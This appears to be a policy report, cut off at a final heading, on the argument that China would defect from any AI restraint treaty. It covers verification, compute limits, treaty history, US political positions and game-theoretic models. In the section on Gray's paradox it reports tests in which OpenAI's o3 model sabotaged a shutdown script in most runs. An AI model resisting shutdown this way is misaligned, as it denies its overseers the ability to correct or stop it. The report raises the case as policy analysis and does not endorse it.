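# The argument that China would defect from any international AI agreement

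## What does the argument claim, and about what kind of agreement?

The claim that China would defect from any international agreement on artificial intelligence is one of the most common objections to limiting the technology by treaty. The United States and China have the two leading AI industries, so a limit that excluded either would do little to restrain AI development. Opponents of such limits argue that China would refuse to join, or would sign and then violate the agreement while the United States complied and fell behind. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) quotes a short version of the argument that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

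The dispute is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work that produces them. People want to limit it for several reasons, but loss of control dominated the debate in 2026. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can reliably stop them. People fear this most from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. In this report, a restraint agreement is any agreement under which states limit, slow or halt some AI development.

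### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. China will defect from a restraint agreement, either by staying out of it or by joining and breaking it.
2. If China cheats, meaning that it joins and secretly breaks the rules, the United States will not find out in time.
3. A state that pushes ahead while its rival holds back gains a decisive advantage.
4. Therefore a restraint agreement would harm the United States more than racing does.

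Serious people hold each of these views. Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, asserts the first two almost word for word in his May 2026 essay *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He writes that China is very unlikely to accept meaningful constraints, that nobody could verify an agreement if it did, and that it would probably not comply. Bessent has made the third claim, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", at an event that ChinaTechNews covered in *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

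Much of the argument depends on the words "in time" in premise 2, which mean early enough to respond before the cheater has a decisive advantage. A six-month delay in catching a cheater might be harmless if the cheater needs two years to gain that advantage, but too long if it needs three months. How good detection has to be therefore depends on how fast a lead in AI turns into power.

The argument is also missing a premise. Premises 1 to 3 describe how badly a broken agreement could go, but the conclusion compares that outcome with racing, which none of them covers. Someone who expects an unrestrained race to end in loss of control could accept all three premises and still prefer to risk an agreement.

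Chinese leaders could reason the same way about the United States. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, points out that if China restrained its developers while believing that American labs were secretly advancing, it would have every reason to defect. Neither side can rationally hold back without some confidence that the other is holding back too.

### Staying out and cheating

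"Defection" covers two very different kinds of conduct. One is openly refusing to join. Washington would know that China had not signed and could decline to bind itself, though some diplomatic effort would have been wasted. Premise 2 is then irrelevant, and premise 3 matters only if the United States restrains itself anyway.

The evidence on whether China would stay out of an agreement consists of what its officials say, what they ask for in talks and what they stand to gain. Some of this evidence supports the argument. On September 14, 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the American discussion "fear-mongering", according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea of new guardrails the same day, so neither government was offering the other a deal. A refusal can be met with better terms, more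 pressure or patience, as in ordinary bargaining. McGuire favors pressure through tighter export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or AI technology abroad. On this view, China would want a deal if it had fallen far enough behind, because the deal would also constrain American AI.

Judging whether China would cheat requires different evidence, such as how it has behaved under treaties it did join and how easily a country can hide a large AI project. The main remedy for cheating is verification, the methods parties use to check whether others are complying. Some methods, such as placing inspectors in data centers, need the other side's consent, but a state can use its own intelligence tools, such as satellites and intercepts, without it. These tools are called national technical means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025)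 holds verification to a high standard, assuming an adversary that might spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks.

Evidence of one kind of defection can count against the other. A government that planned to cheat would want the treaty signed, because it gains only once its rival is bound. One that haggles or refuses may expect to have to comply. Defenders of the argument disagree about which kind to expect from China. McGuire expects Beijing to resist real constraints, but in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the fullest statement of the case, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect it to seek a treaty in order to cheat on it.

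A state can also join, comply for years and then withdraw. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, uses Japan as its example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleship tonnage, and Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934. Its exit was as visible as a refusal to join, but by then, R Street argues, the other signatories had reorganized their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognized. For hidden violation, R Street cites the Soviet Union, which secretly built a huge biological weapons program after signing the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The corresponding fear in AI is breakout, a dash for a decisive capability by a state that abandons or evades an agreement. If the breakout is open, the other states are protected by being able to resume work quickly, and inspectors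 add little.

### Why limits on AI are mostly limits on compute

Parties to the naval treaty could count tonnage. R Street objects that AI has no equivalent, because the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) is a poor guide to what the model can do, and a lawful research program looks like an unlawful one from outside.

Most proposals focus on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or in total arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes the appeal: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and model capabilities are not. Large clusters of AI chips are detectable because they fill whole buildings and draw enormous amounts of electricity. Governments can deny chips to a buyer because few firms can make them, and inspectors can count them.

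Frontier training also uses concentrated compute. Training the most capable systems takes months and uses a large fraction of a company's computing power, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). A September 2026 essay on crisis planning, *The Scramble: Getting in Position to Pace the Frontier*, suggests that only a few data centers could host the most important runs. If so, a treaty's inspectors would have few sites to watch, at least among those they knew about.

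Compute also helps explain who is ahead. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as American firms, though purchases, smuggling and rented cloud access add to its supply. Chhabra (2025), in Senate testimony, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. If China cheated on an agreement, it would therefore start with less compute than the United States, and compute is what inspectors would count.

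Still, compute is only a proxy for capability. Better methods extract more capability from the same chips, so a fixed cap on compute becomes less restrictive each year. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a follower develop a capable model with less compute. An agreement that counted only chips would not account for either.

### From hotlines to a halt

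Opponents often speak of "any" agreement with China, but agreements vary in how much China could gain by breaking them, from almost nothing to possibly everything. Premise 3 is plausible only toward the upper end of that range.

Incident hotlines and shared testing practices are at the bottom. The two governments have agreed on a channel for serious incidents and expect to exchange testing practices, as ChinaTechNews reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If China stayed silent during an emergency, the United States would miss a warning, but it would not have received one without the agreement either. China might learn something from American testers, and McGuire suspects that it values safety dialogues mainly as a way to get technology, but no American lab would have slowed down. R Street, which opposes binding limits, accepts hotlines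 and regular talks.

Sharing safety research would do nearly as little harm if China acted in bad faith. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to publish their work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) and on control. It argues that publishing might be worthwhile even if China shared nothing in return, since Chinese models would become less likely to escape control. IFP, another think tank, proposed in August 2026 that the two governments jointly write guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. If China took part in bad faith, it could study how Americans planned to catch cheaters, which would do real but limited harm.

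The next kind of agreement sets narrow limits on extreme misuse, such as a promise not to release models that could help someone build a biological weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers a grand bargain on AI competition neither realistic nor desirable, but supports talks limited to extreme risks that neither government can contain alone. If China broke such a promise, it might win customers for a model it had agreed to withhold, but it would also be arming terrorists who could attack China. McGuire acknowledges this shared danger.

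More is at stake with pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Coordination between democracies and authoritarian governments was the last of his three steps. Wagman would have the parties negotiate when to slow or pause specified work, but not the general speed of AI development. The work would slow or pause once agreed warning signs appeared, such as AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research by themselves.

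How much China could gain by cheating on a pacing deal depends on how long the deal lasts compared with the American lead. McGuire put that lead at eight months. *The Scramble* guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, partly because it would no longer have newer American models to distill. On that guess, if China violated a three-month interim deal from the first day, it would still be seven to eleven months short of that point when the deal ended. Amodei hopes that pacing could allow "an extra year or two" for safety work. If only American companies stopped for that long, they could lose their entire lead, though they would lose less of it if they just slowed down.

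Of the possible AI agreements, a halt on superintelligence, such as the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted, would give a country the most to gain by cheating. Because everyone else would have stopped, a secret project could move slowly and still reach superintelligence first, as long as it stayed secret. But if advocates of a halt are right about the danger, the cheater might lose control of the superintelligence and suffer the disaster along with everyone else. This risk would deter China only if its leaders believed it was real.

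Two agreements with the same aim can also differ in how much a party gains by defecting. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) says that agreements resting on verification would probably be more stable if they made it harder for a defector to build a large lead. Such agreements look fragile because a party can defect suddenly, but a rival that has kept its chips and engineers can restart its AI work too.

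It is unclear where the two governments will end up on this scale. Trump said on November 20, 2026 that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*), but the phrase could describe almost any of these arrangements.

### Unilateral and mutual pauses

Public debate often doesn't get this far, because one side proposes a mutual pause and the other attacks a unilateral one. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, caricatured the exchange in a 2026 dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. A Supporter suggests that America negotiate a transparent, enforceable pause with China. An Opponent answers that China would destroy America during a unilateral pause. The Supporter asks whether the Opponent is really worried that China would refuse or break the deal, or that people would lose the benefits of AI or the chatbots they already use, and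 answers each concern. The Opponent keeps denouncing a unilateral pause.

Alexander backs up the joke with quotations from advocates. PauseAI, an activist group, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent, wants enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt so that no country has to stop alone and lose ground. David Krueger, who gave the keynote speech at recent protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a pause first, then the United States and China, and then the rest of the world, with the pauses conditional so that nobody has to stop alone.

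The dialogue is unfair to better opponents such as McGuire and R Street, who both discuss agreements that China would have signed. An opponent who is certain that China will cheat undetected can also honestly call a mutual pause unilateral. But "unilateral pause" is then a prediction that depends on premises 1 and 2, not a description of what the advocates are asking for.

Alexander's remark that "almost nobody" wants a unilateral pause is fair, but some people support unilateral measures that would slow AI development without pausing it. The Substack essay *America First*, from the summer of 2026, suggests that if Chinese labs advance largely by copying American models, pacing in the United States alone might slow both countries, though its author calls the idea speculation. *The Scramble* says the United States has some room to move first within its lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace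 the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but also announces steps that Anthropic is taking by itself. China cannot defect from measures that require nothing of it, so the objection to them is instead about how much of its lead the United States can safely give up.

### What the premises leave open

For agreements that do bind both countries, this report begins with the argument's strongest defenders and their reasons for making it. The next question, a logical one, is when a treaty that China might break is worse for the United States than no treaty. Testing premise 1 requires evidence about whether China has kept its commitments on arms control, trade, cyber operations and the environment, and about what it has said and done on AI safety. The premise also depends on whether China would join an agreement that Washington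 proposed, and what reasons it would have to comply once it had joined. Premise 2 depends on whether China could secretly develop frontier AI without the United States noticing in time. How far premise 3 holds depends partly on what Washington could do if China cheated or stayed out.

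## How do its defenders make the case?

The fullest defense of the argument is an article by Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg, which the National Institute for Public Policy, a defense think tank in Virginia, first published on July 13, 2026. Dodge is a research scholar at the institute, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the article's middle section, using ideas from a conversation with one of them. That section contains most of what the article says about inspection and export controls.

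### Who would obey a treaty

Defenders argue that companies in the United States and allied countries mostly follow a treaty's rules because the law enforces them, while in China the Communist Party stands above the courts. Dodge and Hochberg write that party members "will ensure that such regulations are not obeyed in China," and that Beijing "intends to cheat." As evidence, they cite China's trade record, saying it has accepted the access to foreign markets that agreements gave it while using state power to stop other countries from enforcing its obligations.

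Chinese leaders could violate a treaty in secret more easily than an American president could. A president who wanted a company to do so would have to worry about engineers who can talk to reporters, lawyers and Congress. But leaders who can exempt their labs from a rule can also shut them down if they want the rule to hold. Defenders of the argument still have to explain why Chinese leaders would want to cheat.

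### What a follower gains when the leader slows

Dodge and Hochberg argue that China has "a strong preference" for AI arms control because it is losing. China is behind in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, and in the chips that run them. It would therefore benefit from "slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up."

How much the trailing country gains depends on where the treaty sets the limit. If the United States is eight months ahead and both countries comply with a freeze at their current levels, the gap stays at eight months. If China cheats on the freeze, it gains for as long as the violation stays hidden. If the treaty instead sets a ceiling a little above the best American models, China can legally catch up and erase the American lead. The article does not separate these cases, but the ceiling may be the most awkward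 for supporters of a treaty, because even perfect verification would not stop China from catching up.

As evidence that China wants a treaty, the article cites Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 global action plan for AI governance and his proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg see this as a bid to write the rules, delay the leader and spread American technology to China and its friends. They compare it to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the technology and trained people from such programs ended up in nuclear weapons projects, and the article's notes discuss India, Pakistan and Iran.

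That precedent counts against agreements to share technology, but an agreement to limit AI need not involve any sharing. The evidence about Li's plan is weak for a similar reason. The article says Li proposed cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, none of which would require an American lab to slow down. A government that wants a seat on a rule-making body may not want a cap on frontier AI.

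The article also says that Chinese labs distill American models. If so, an American slowdown would slow China somewhat too, so China would gain less from it than the article assumes.

### Whether there is anything to count

Arms control usually limits the number of some object and sends inspectors to count it. Dodge and Hochberg call applying this to AI a category error, because the same model can write a legal brief, run a phishing campaign and design a protein "with no inspectable change in inventory." They write that countries compete over chip-hours, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), engineering talent and electricity, and that none of these "are amenable to inspections or ceilings."

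The example is a good argument against a treaty that bans particular uses of AI. Such a ban would be very hard to verify, because an inspector at a data center cannot tell whether the model inside is drafting contracts or designing pathogens. A limit on compute avoids this problem, because the inspector needs to know only how many chips there are and roughly how heavily they are being used.

The article cites no source for its claim that nobody can inspect or cap these inputs, and the claim is much stronger for some inputs than for others. A thief can carry model weights out of a building on a drive, but a large cluster of chips is hard to hide. Talent is in between, since governments can restrict engineers' travel but not their knowledge.

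### Denying the inputs instead

The article recommends that the United States instead impose strict export controls on the "entire stack," with allied countries enforcing them too. The controls would cover hardware, cloud access, intellectual property, software, talent flows and even "the chips already in the wild." The article also recommends that American companies move as fast as they can in the meantime.

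This is hard to reconcile with the claim about inspection. The article lists compute and talent both among the things nobody can cap and among the things Washington should ration. To control chips already in circulation, officials would have to find out where they are, and a treaty inspector would want the same information. The article concedes that smuggling and rented cloud access get around current controls, and it calls for more rigor. But if more rigor can make export controls work, it could also help verify a treaty.

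The best reply is in the article's conclusion, which says of restricting adversaries' access, "This will not involve their cooperation." Export controls apply at a few factories outside China. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used for the most advanced chips, and that export restrictions keep China from legally buying them. Washington needs Dutch but not Chinese consent for those restrictions. Treaty inspectors, by contrast, would work inside China, at sites that Beijing had agreed to open.

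Failure also does less harm under denial than under a treaty. If a tenth of the forbidden chips get through an embargo, China still goes without the rest and American labs have not slowed down, so the embargo can still be better than none. If China hides a tenth of its compute from a treaty, the United States has restrained itself while China has not fully done so, which might be worse than having no treaty.

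I think this reply successfully defends the policy, but not the claim that AI inputs cannot be counted. Export controls also leave gaps that an agreement might fill. They cannot limit the chips China makes for itself. The article puts the "half-life" of the current chokepoints at five to ten years, so the strategy weakens with time. Denying chips to China does not make an American lab less likely to lose control of its own systems.

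Washington could also combine denial with an agreement. It could keep its export controls while it negotiated, and its knowledge of how many foreign chips had reached China would give inspectors a starting figure to check.

### Gray's paradox

Dodge and Hochberg support these practical objections with a more general theory from the strategist Colin Gray, whose 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* argued that arms control works only between states that do not need it. States need arms control when they might go to war, but the hostility that makes war possible also makes them reject or evade serious limits. States that trust each other enough to accept such limits, such as the United States and Britain, have no reason to ask for them. On this view, rivals will sign treaties only about weapons that neither side badly wants.

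Applied to AI, the theory allows for hotlines and dialogues between Washington and Beijing, but not for a treaty that limits either side's most advanced work. Better verification wouldn't change this, because the two governments would never agree to limits worth verifying. The theory fits a China that stays out of serious agreements, while the article describes China as eager to sign one. Both can be right only if China would sign without intending to comply.

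Gray's theory is difficult to test. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, and to let inspectors watch. The treaty looks like a counterexample, since each side still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. A defender of Gray can answer that Mikhail Gorbachev had already begun to end the rivalry. But if defenders can explain every success by saying either that the limits were trivial or that the rivalry was fading, no treaty could count against the theory.

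A second objection is specific to AI. Gray was writing about weapons that are dangerous because a rival might use them. But a state might lose control of its own AI systems, so hostile countries might each want limits for their own protection, and friendly countries might need them too if their companies were competing hard.

Dodge and Hochberg themselves supply some of the evidence for this. They describe tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told OpenAI's o3 model that it was about to be shut down. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. They write that AI is developing, in layman's terms, "a mind of their own," and that finding a way to control its spread is therefore "incredibly important." Yet they conclude that the United States should move as quickly as possible, without asking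 whether haste makes that problem worse.

Still, a weaker version of Gray's theory has some force. A government that fears its rival is likely to discount a danger the two share, especially when experts disagree about how large that danger is.

### Detection and will in the historical cases

History is the article's other support. Its precedents failed in different ways, and the differences matter because inspectors can fix only some of them.

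The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 capped the German army at 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and an air force. Germany evaded it from early on, partly by training pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. Allied inspectors worked in Germany until 1927 and reported many violations. As Dodge and Hochberg say, the other parties knew about the violations but lacked the political will to enforce the treaty. In March 1935 Hitler announced an air force and conscription. Three months later Britain signed a naval agreement that allowed Germany a fleet 35 percent the size of its own. The treaty failed mainly because the other parties would not enforce it, and better inspectors would not have changed that.

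The article briefly discusses Soviet nuclear arms control, saying Moscow had an "extremely poor track record of compliance" and referring readers to a State Department report for examples of Russian violations. In the best-known Soviet case, detection and the American response both worked, though the response took six years. American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses prohibited a radar of that type in that location. Washington protested for years while staying in the treaty. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never gone into operation.

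The United States fared worse with a later Russian violation. It detected a new Russian cruise missile before Russia deployed it, and in 2014 publicly accused Russia of testing it in breach of the 1987 treaty. The response did not stop Russia, which had deployed the missile by the time the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The secret Soviet biological weapons program is the case most favorable to the argument. R Street uses it, but Dodge and Hochberg leave it out. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its program using a civilian pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat as cover. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The United States voiced its suspicions the next year, but Moscow blamed contaminated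 meat, and some American scientists found that explanation plausible.

Western governments learned the program's real scale only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992. This was mainly a failure of detection, which lasted about 17 years. The response was also weak, as no country filed a formal complaint under the convention. Complaints went to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

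As long as training requires enormous data centers, a secret frontier AI project seems more like the Siberian radar than the germ laboratory. If a small, ordinary-looking site were enough, it would be more like the laboratory. The speed of the response is a separate problem, because six years of protest was tolerable for an unfinished radar but would be useless against a breakout that took six months.

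Dodge and Hochberg add a less familiar lesson from the Cold War, arguing that treaties kept the United States from learning about the weapons they covered while a cheater went on learning. Biological weapons are a good example, because President Nixon had ended the American offensive program in 1969. An American AI industry that stopped frontier work would likewise know less about what a hidden Chinese project could do. This applies much more to a long halt than to pacing, under which research continues.

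### Trump's version of the argument

President Trump reaches a similar conclusion without predicting that China would cheat. In mid-September 2026, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down. Two days later, Trump told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). He also denounced a "sick conspiracy" against AI, according to *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (CNA, 2026).

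Trump says the AI slowdown is a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media called the slowdown proposal an American containment strategy, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026).

Trump gave his reasons most clearly on September 26, just after a three-day summit with Xi. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Three days later he promised never to stifle AI's growth, and again gave the US lead as his reason (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026). He also said that day that joint action with China could give away American secrets, and that the contest for superintelligence would have one winner and one loser. The source for these last two remarks is 观察者网's *特朗普泼脏水* (2026), a hostile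 Chinese account that drew on the South China Morning Post.

None of these remarks depends on China acting in bad faith. Even if China kept a treaty to the letter, the country in front would still be giving something up. Better verification will not change the mind of someone who reasons this way, though he might change it if China caught up or if he came to fear the technology itself. Trump also doesn't address the obvious difficulty that a country with a large lead could slow down and still stay ahead.

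His conduct has been more flexible than his statements. At the same summit, he and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," which the White House said would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

### Members of Congress

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, predicted that China would cheat in a letter to five senior officials dated May 13, during Trump's visit to Beijing. In the letter, which appears in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026), he writes that calls for arms control ignore "the CCP's long history of deception and non-compliance with its international commitments." He adds that compliance would be harder to monitor than it was for nuclear weapons, and that adversaries frequently violated nuclear agreements anyway.

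In the same letter, Banks criticizes a laissez-faire approach to AI and says there are unresolved questions about whether people can keep powerful systems under control. But he also says the United States must be first to build AI that outperforms humans at AI research.

The letter offers a test for deciding when to talk to Beijing. If the United States would want to adopt a policy alone for security reasons, "even if we knew the PRC may cheat," then it should ask China to do the same. A rule that labs must protect their models from theft would pass, since it helps the United States whatever China does. A mutual pause would almost always fail the test, because its supporters want it only if China pauses too. The test makes sense for a government certain that China will cheat, but it cannot show that the certainty is justified. It also rules out every bargain in which each side gives up something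 in return for the other's restraint.

Other members argue mainly from the importance of winning. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, opened the June 2025 hearing recorded in the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) by calling the contest a new Cold War in which the party was "not playing fair." Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project," because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else. Both hold premise 3, and neither needed to discuss treaties to do so.

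People who want to win can still differ widely about agreements, as two exchanges at the hearing show. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that the United States had to win, but he also wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme uses of AI. The defense analyst Thomas Mahnken answered that "we are so far from that at this point," which he blamed on uncertainty about how AI would develop, without mentioning Chinese cheating.

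Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's AI center, distinguished a commercial race, which he wanted America to win, from a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time." He said there could be room to discuss guardrails with Beijing, given suitable verification.

Denying China advanced chips has support from both parties. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep these chips from the Chinese military and surveillance apparatus, has sponsors as far apart as Elizabeth Warren and Tom Cotton, according to Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). Congress is split on negotiation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on frontier AI, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi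 Jinping*. A senator can vote to withhold chips from China without believing that China would break every agreement.

### Anthropic's use of the lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published the day after Banks's letter, combines those positions. It describes a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI as one of the greatest threats to a good outcome, and it recommends much of the denial policy that Dodge and Hochberg want. It proposes closing the loopholes in chip controls, restricting Chinese access to American models and punishing distillation. The company thinks these measures could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in them, since it sells models that compete with Chinese ones.

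The paper supports safety talks with Chinese experts and says their prospects are best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage." It warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to require them, but it does not argue that China would break a treaty. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was proposing to use some of the US lead to pace AI development.

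Anthropic's representatives have come closer to predicting defection when discussing trade. Chhabra, the company's head of national security, told senators in December 2025 that Beijing wants a deal in which America supplies advanced technology and China licenses exports of basic materials such as rare earths. Even that arrangement, he said, "lasts only until China has fully indigenized the pantheon of advanced technologies." He was predicting that China would leave once it no longer needed the deal, rather than cheat from the start. By the same reasoning, China might keep an AI agreement for as long as it remained behind.

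Dodge and Hochberg argue that if China is behind in AI, it will sign a treaty in order to cheat, whereas Anthropic argues that the United States can then bargain with it on good terms. Both could be right about how a wider American lead would affect China's interest in a treaty. But China would also have to cheat for longer to close a wider lead, which would give the United States more time to notice.

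## When is a treaty that might be broken worse than no treaty?

A treaty that China might break leaves the United States worse off than no treaty if the expected harm from Chinese cheating exceeds the expected gain from mutual restraint. Both depend on what would happen without a treaty, but the argument's premises don't include that comparison. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a way to make it. Much of the dispute is about which of two simple games describes the AI race.

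### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither talked than if both did. The table below applies this to AI and ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Each cell gives the American ranking first and the Chinese one second.

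| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States prefers to race whether China holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). China reasons the same way, so both race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. A treaty doesn't help by itself, since each country would want to break it even if the other complied.

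The political scientist Robert Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) to explain why states that want the same thing can fail to get it. A group of hunters can trap a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal, and the others get nothing.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
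| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the United States wants to race only if China does. Mutual restraint is stable as long as each country trusts the other, but a mutual race is stable too. Jervis points out that a hunter in a stag hunt who voices suspicions makes the others more likely to leave, which gives him more reason to leave himself. American officials who announce that China is certain to cheat could have the same effect on Beijing.

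The tables differ only in whether a country's first choice is to race alone or for both sides to hold back. The defection argument depends on the first case, the prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone brings a decisive advantage, a government that wants power will take the chance. People who fear loss of control usually assume something closer to the second case, the stag hunt, because a country that races alone could still suffer that disaster.

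People can also make racing look unavoidable by leaving out the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memo compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, and it favored building, but it omitted the case where neither did. Bessent's remark that the United States can't pause because China won't also leaves out mutual restraint, though he would presumably answer that China isn't offering it.

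### How much danger turns one game into the other

An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates the chance of losing control at which one game turns into the other. If losing control would be as bad as winning would be good, racing alone stops being attractive once that chance passes 50 percent. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 percent. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%." His claim holds only for someone who thinks losing control would be no worse than winning would be good.

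The threshold does not depend on how bad losing to China would be. Fear of losing gives the United States a reason to race if China is racing, but not to break a treaty that China is keeping.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a similar rule. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. In the paper's model, each country develops AGI either at a baseline speed or faster, with less attention to risk. Going faster improves a country's chance of being first but increases the danger to both countries.

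Suppose coming first is worth 100 points and coming second 40, and that accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 80 percent. Acceleration then raises its expected payoff by 18 points (0.3 times 60). If the added danger lowers that payoff by less than 18 points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the danger lowers it by more, mutual restraint becomes stable, though a mutual race also remains stable.

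Some models produce a prisoner's dilemma by leaving the shared danger out of the payoffs. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so any country that slows down alone loses security. The paper justifies this by treating domination by a rival as an immediate risk and misaligned AI as a future one. Many officials may well think this way, but the formula restates their view without showing that it is right.

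Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Racing makes sense only if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, but a system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be deadly to its owner if it escaped control. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack before the project was finished. Even if the project succeeded, it would give a few people enough power to threaten American democracy. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt.

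This conclusion is too strong. Which game applies depends on how dangerous it is to race alone, but the dangers they describe are greatest when two countries race openly. A country that cheated while its rival kept to the treaty could work slowly and carefully, and nobody would attack a project they didn't know about.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) allows for this difference. In its main example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Both governments much prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would do even better by advancing alone. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, in which a government can seriously fear AI and still be tempted to cheat.

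*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced. Its equations imply that two equal rivals, competing for a winner-takes-all prize with little technical uncertainty, would both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, in which each would pause if it expected the other to pause and race if it expected the other to race. Above that, each would pause even if the other raced. When one country is ahead, the leader and the follower can face different incentives.

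When one country is well ahead, a different pattern can appear, which Roussel and his coauthors call "subversion." The leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races to overtake it. This is close to how defenders of the argument picture China. It can happen even if both countries fear catastrophe equally, because the model assumes that one country still wins the prize when both pause, and the laggard expects to lose. A treaty that guaranteed the laggard a share of the benefits would reduce its incentive to race.

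### When a treaty is better for the United States

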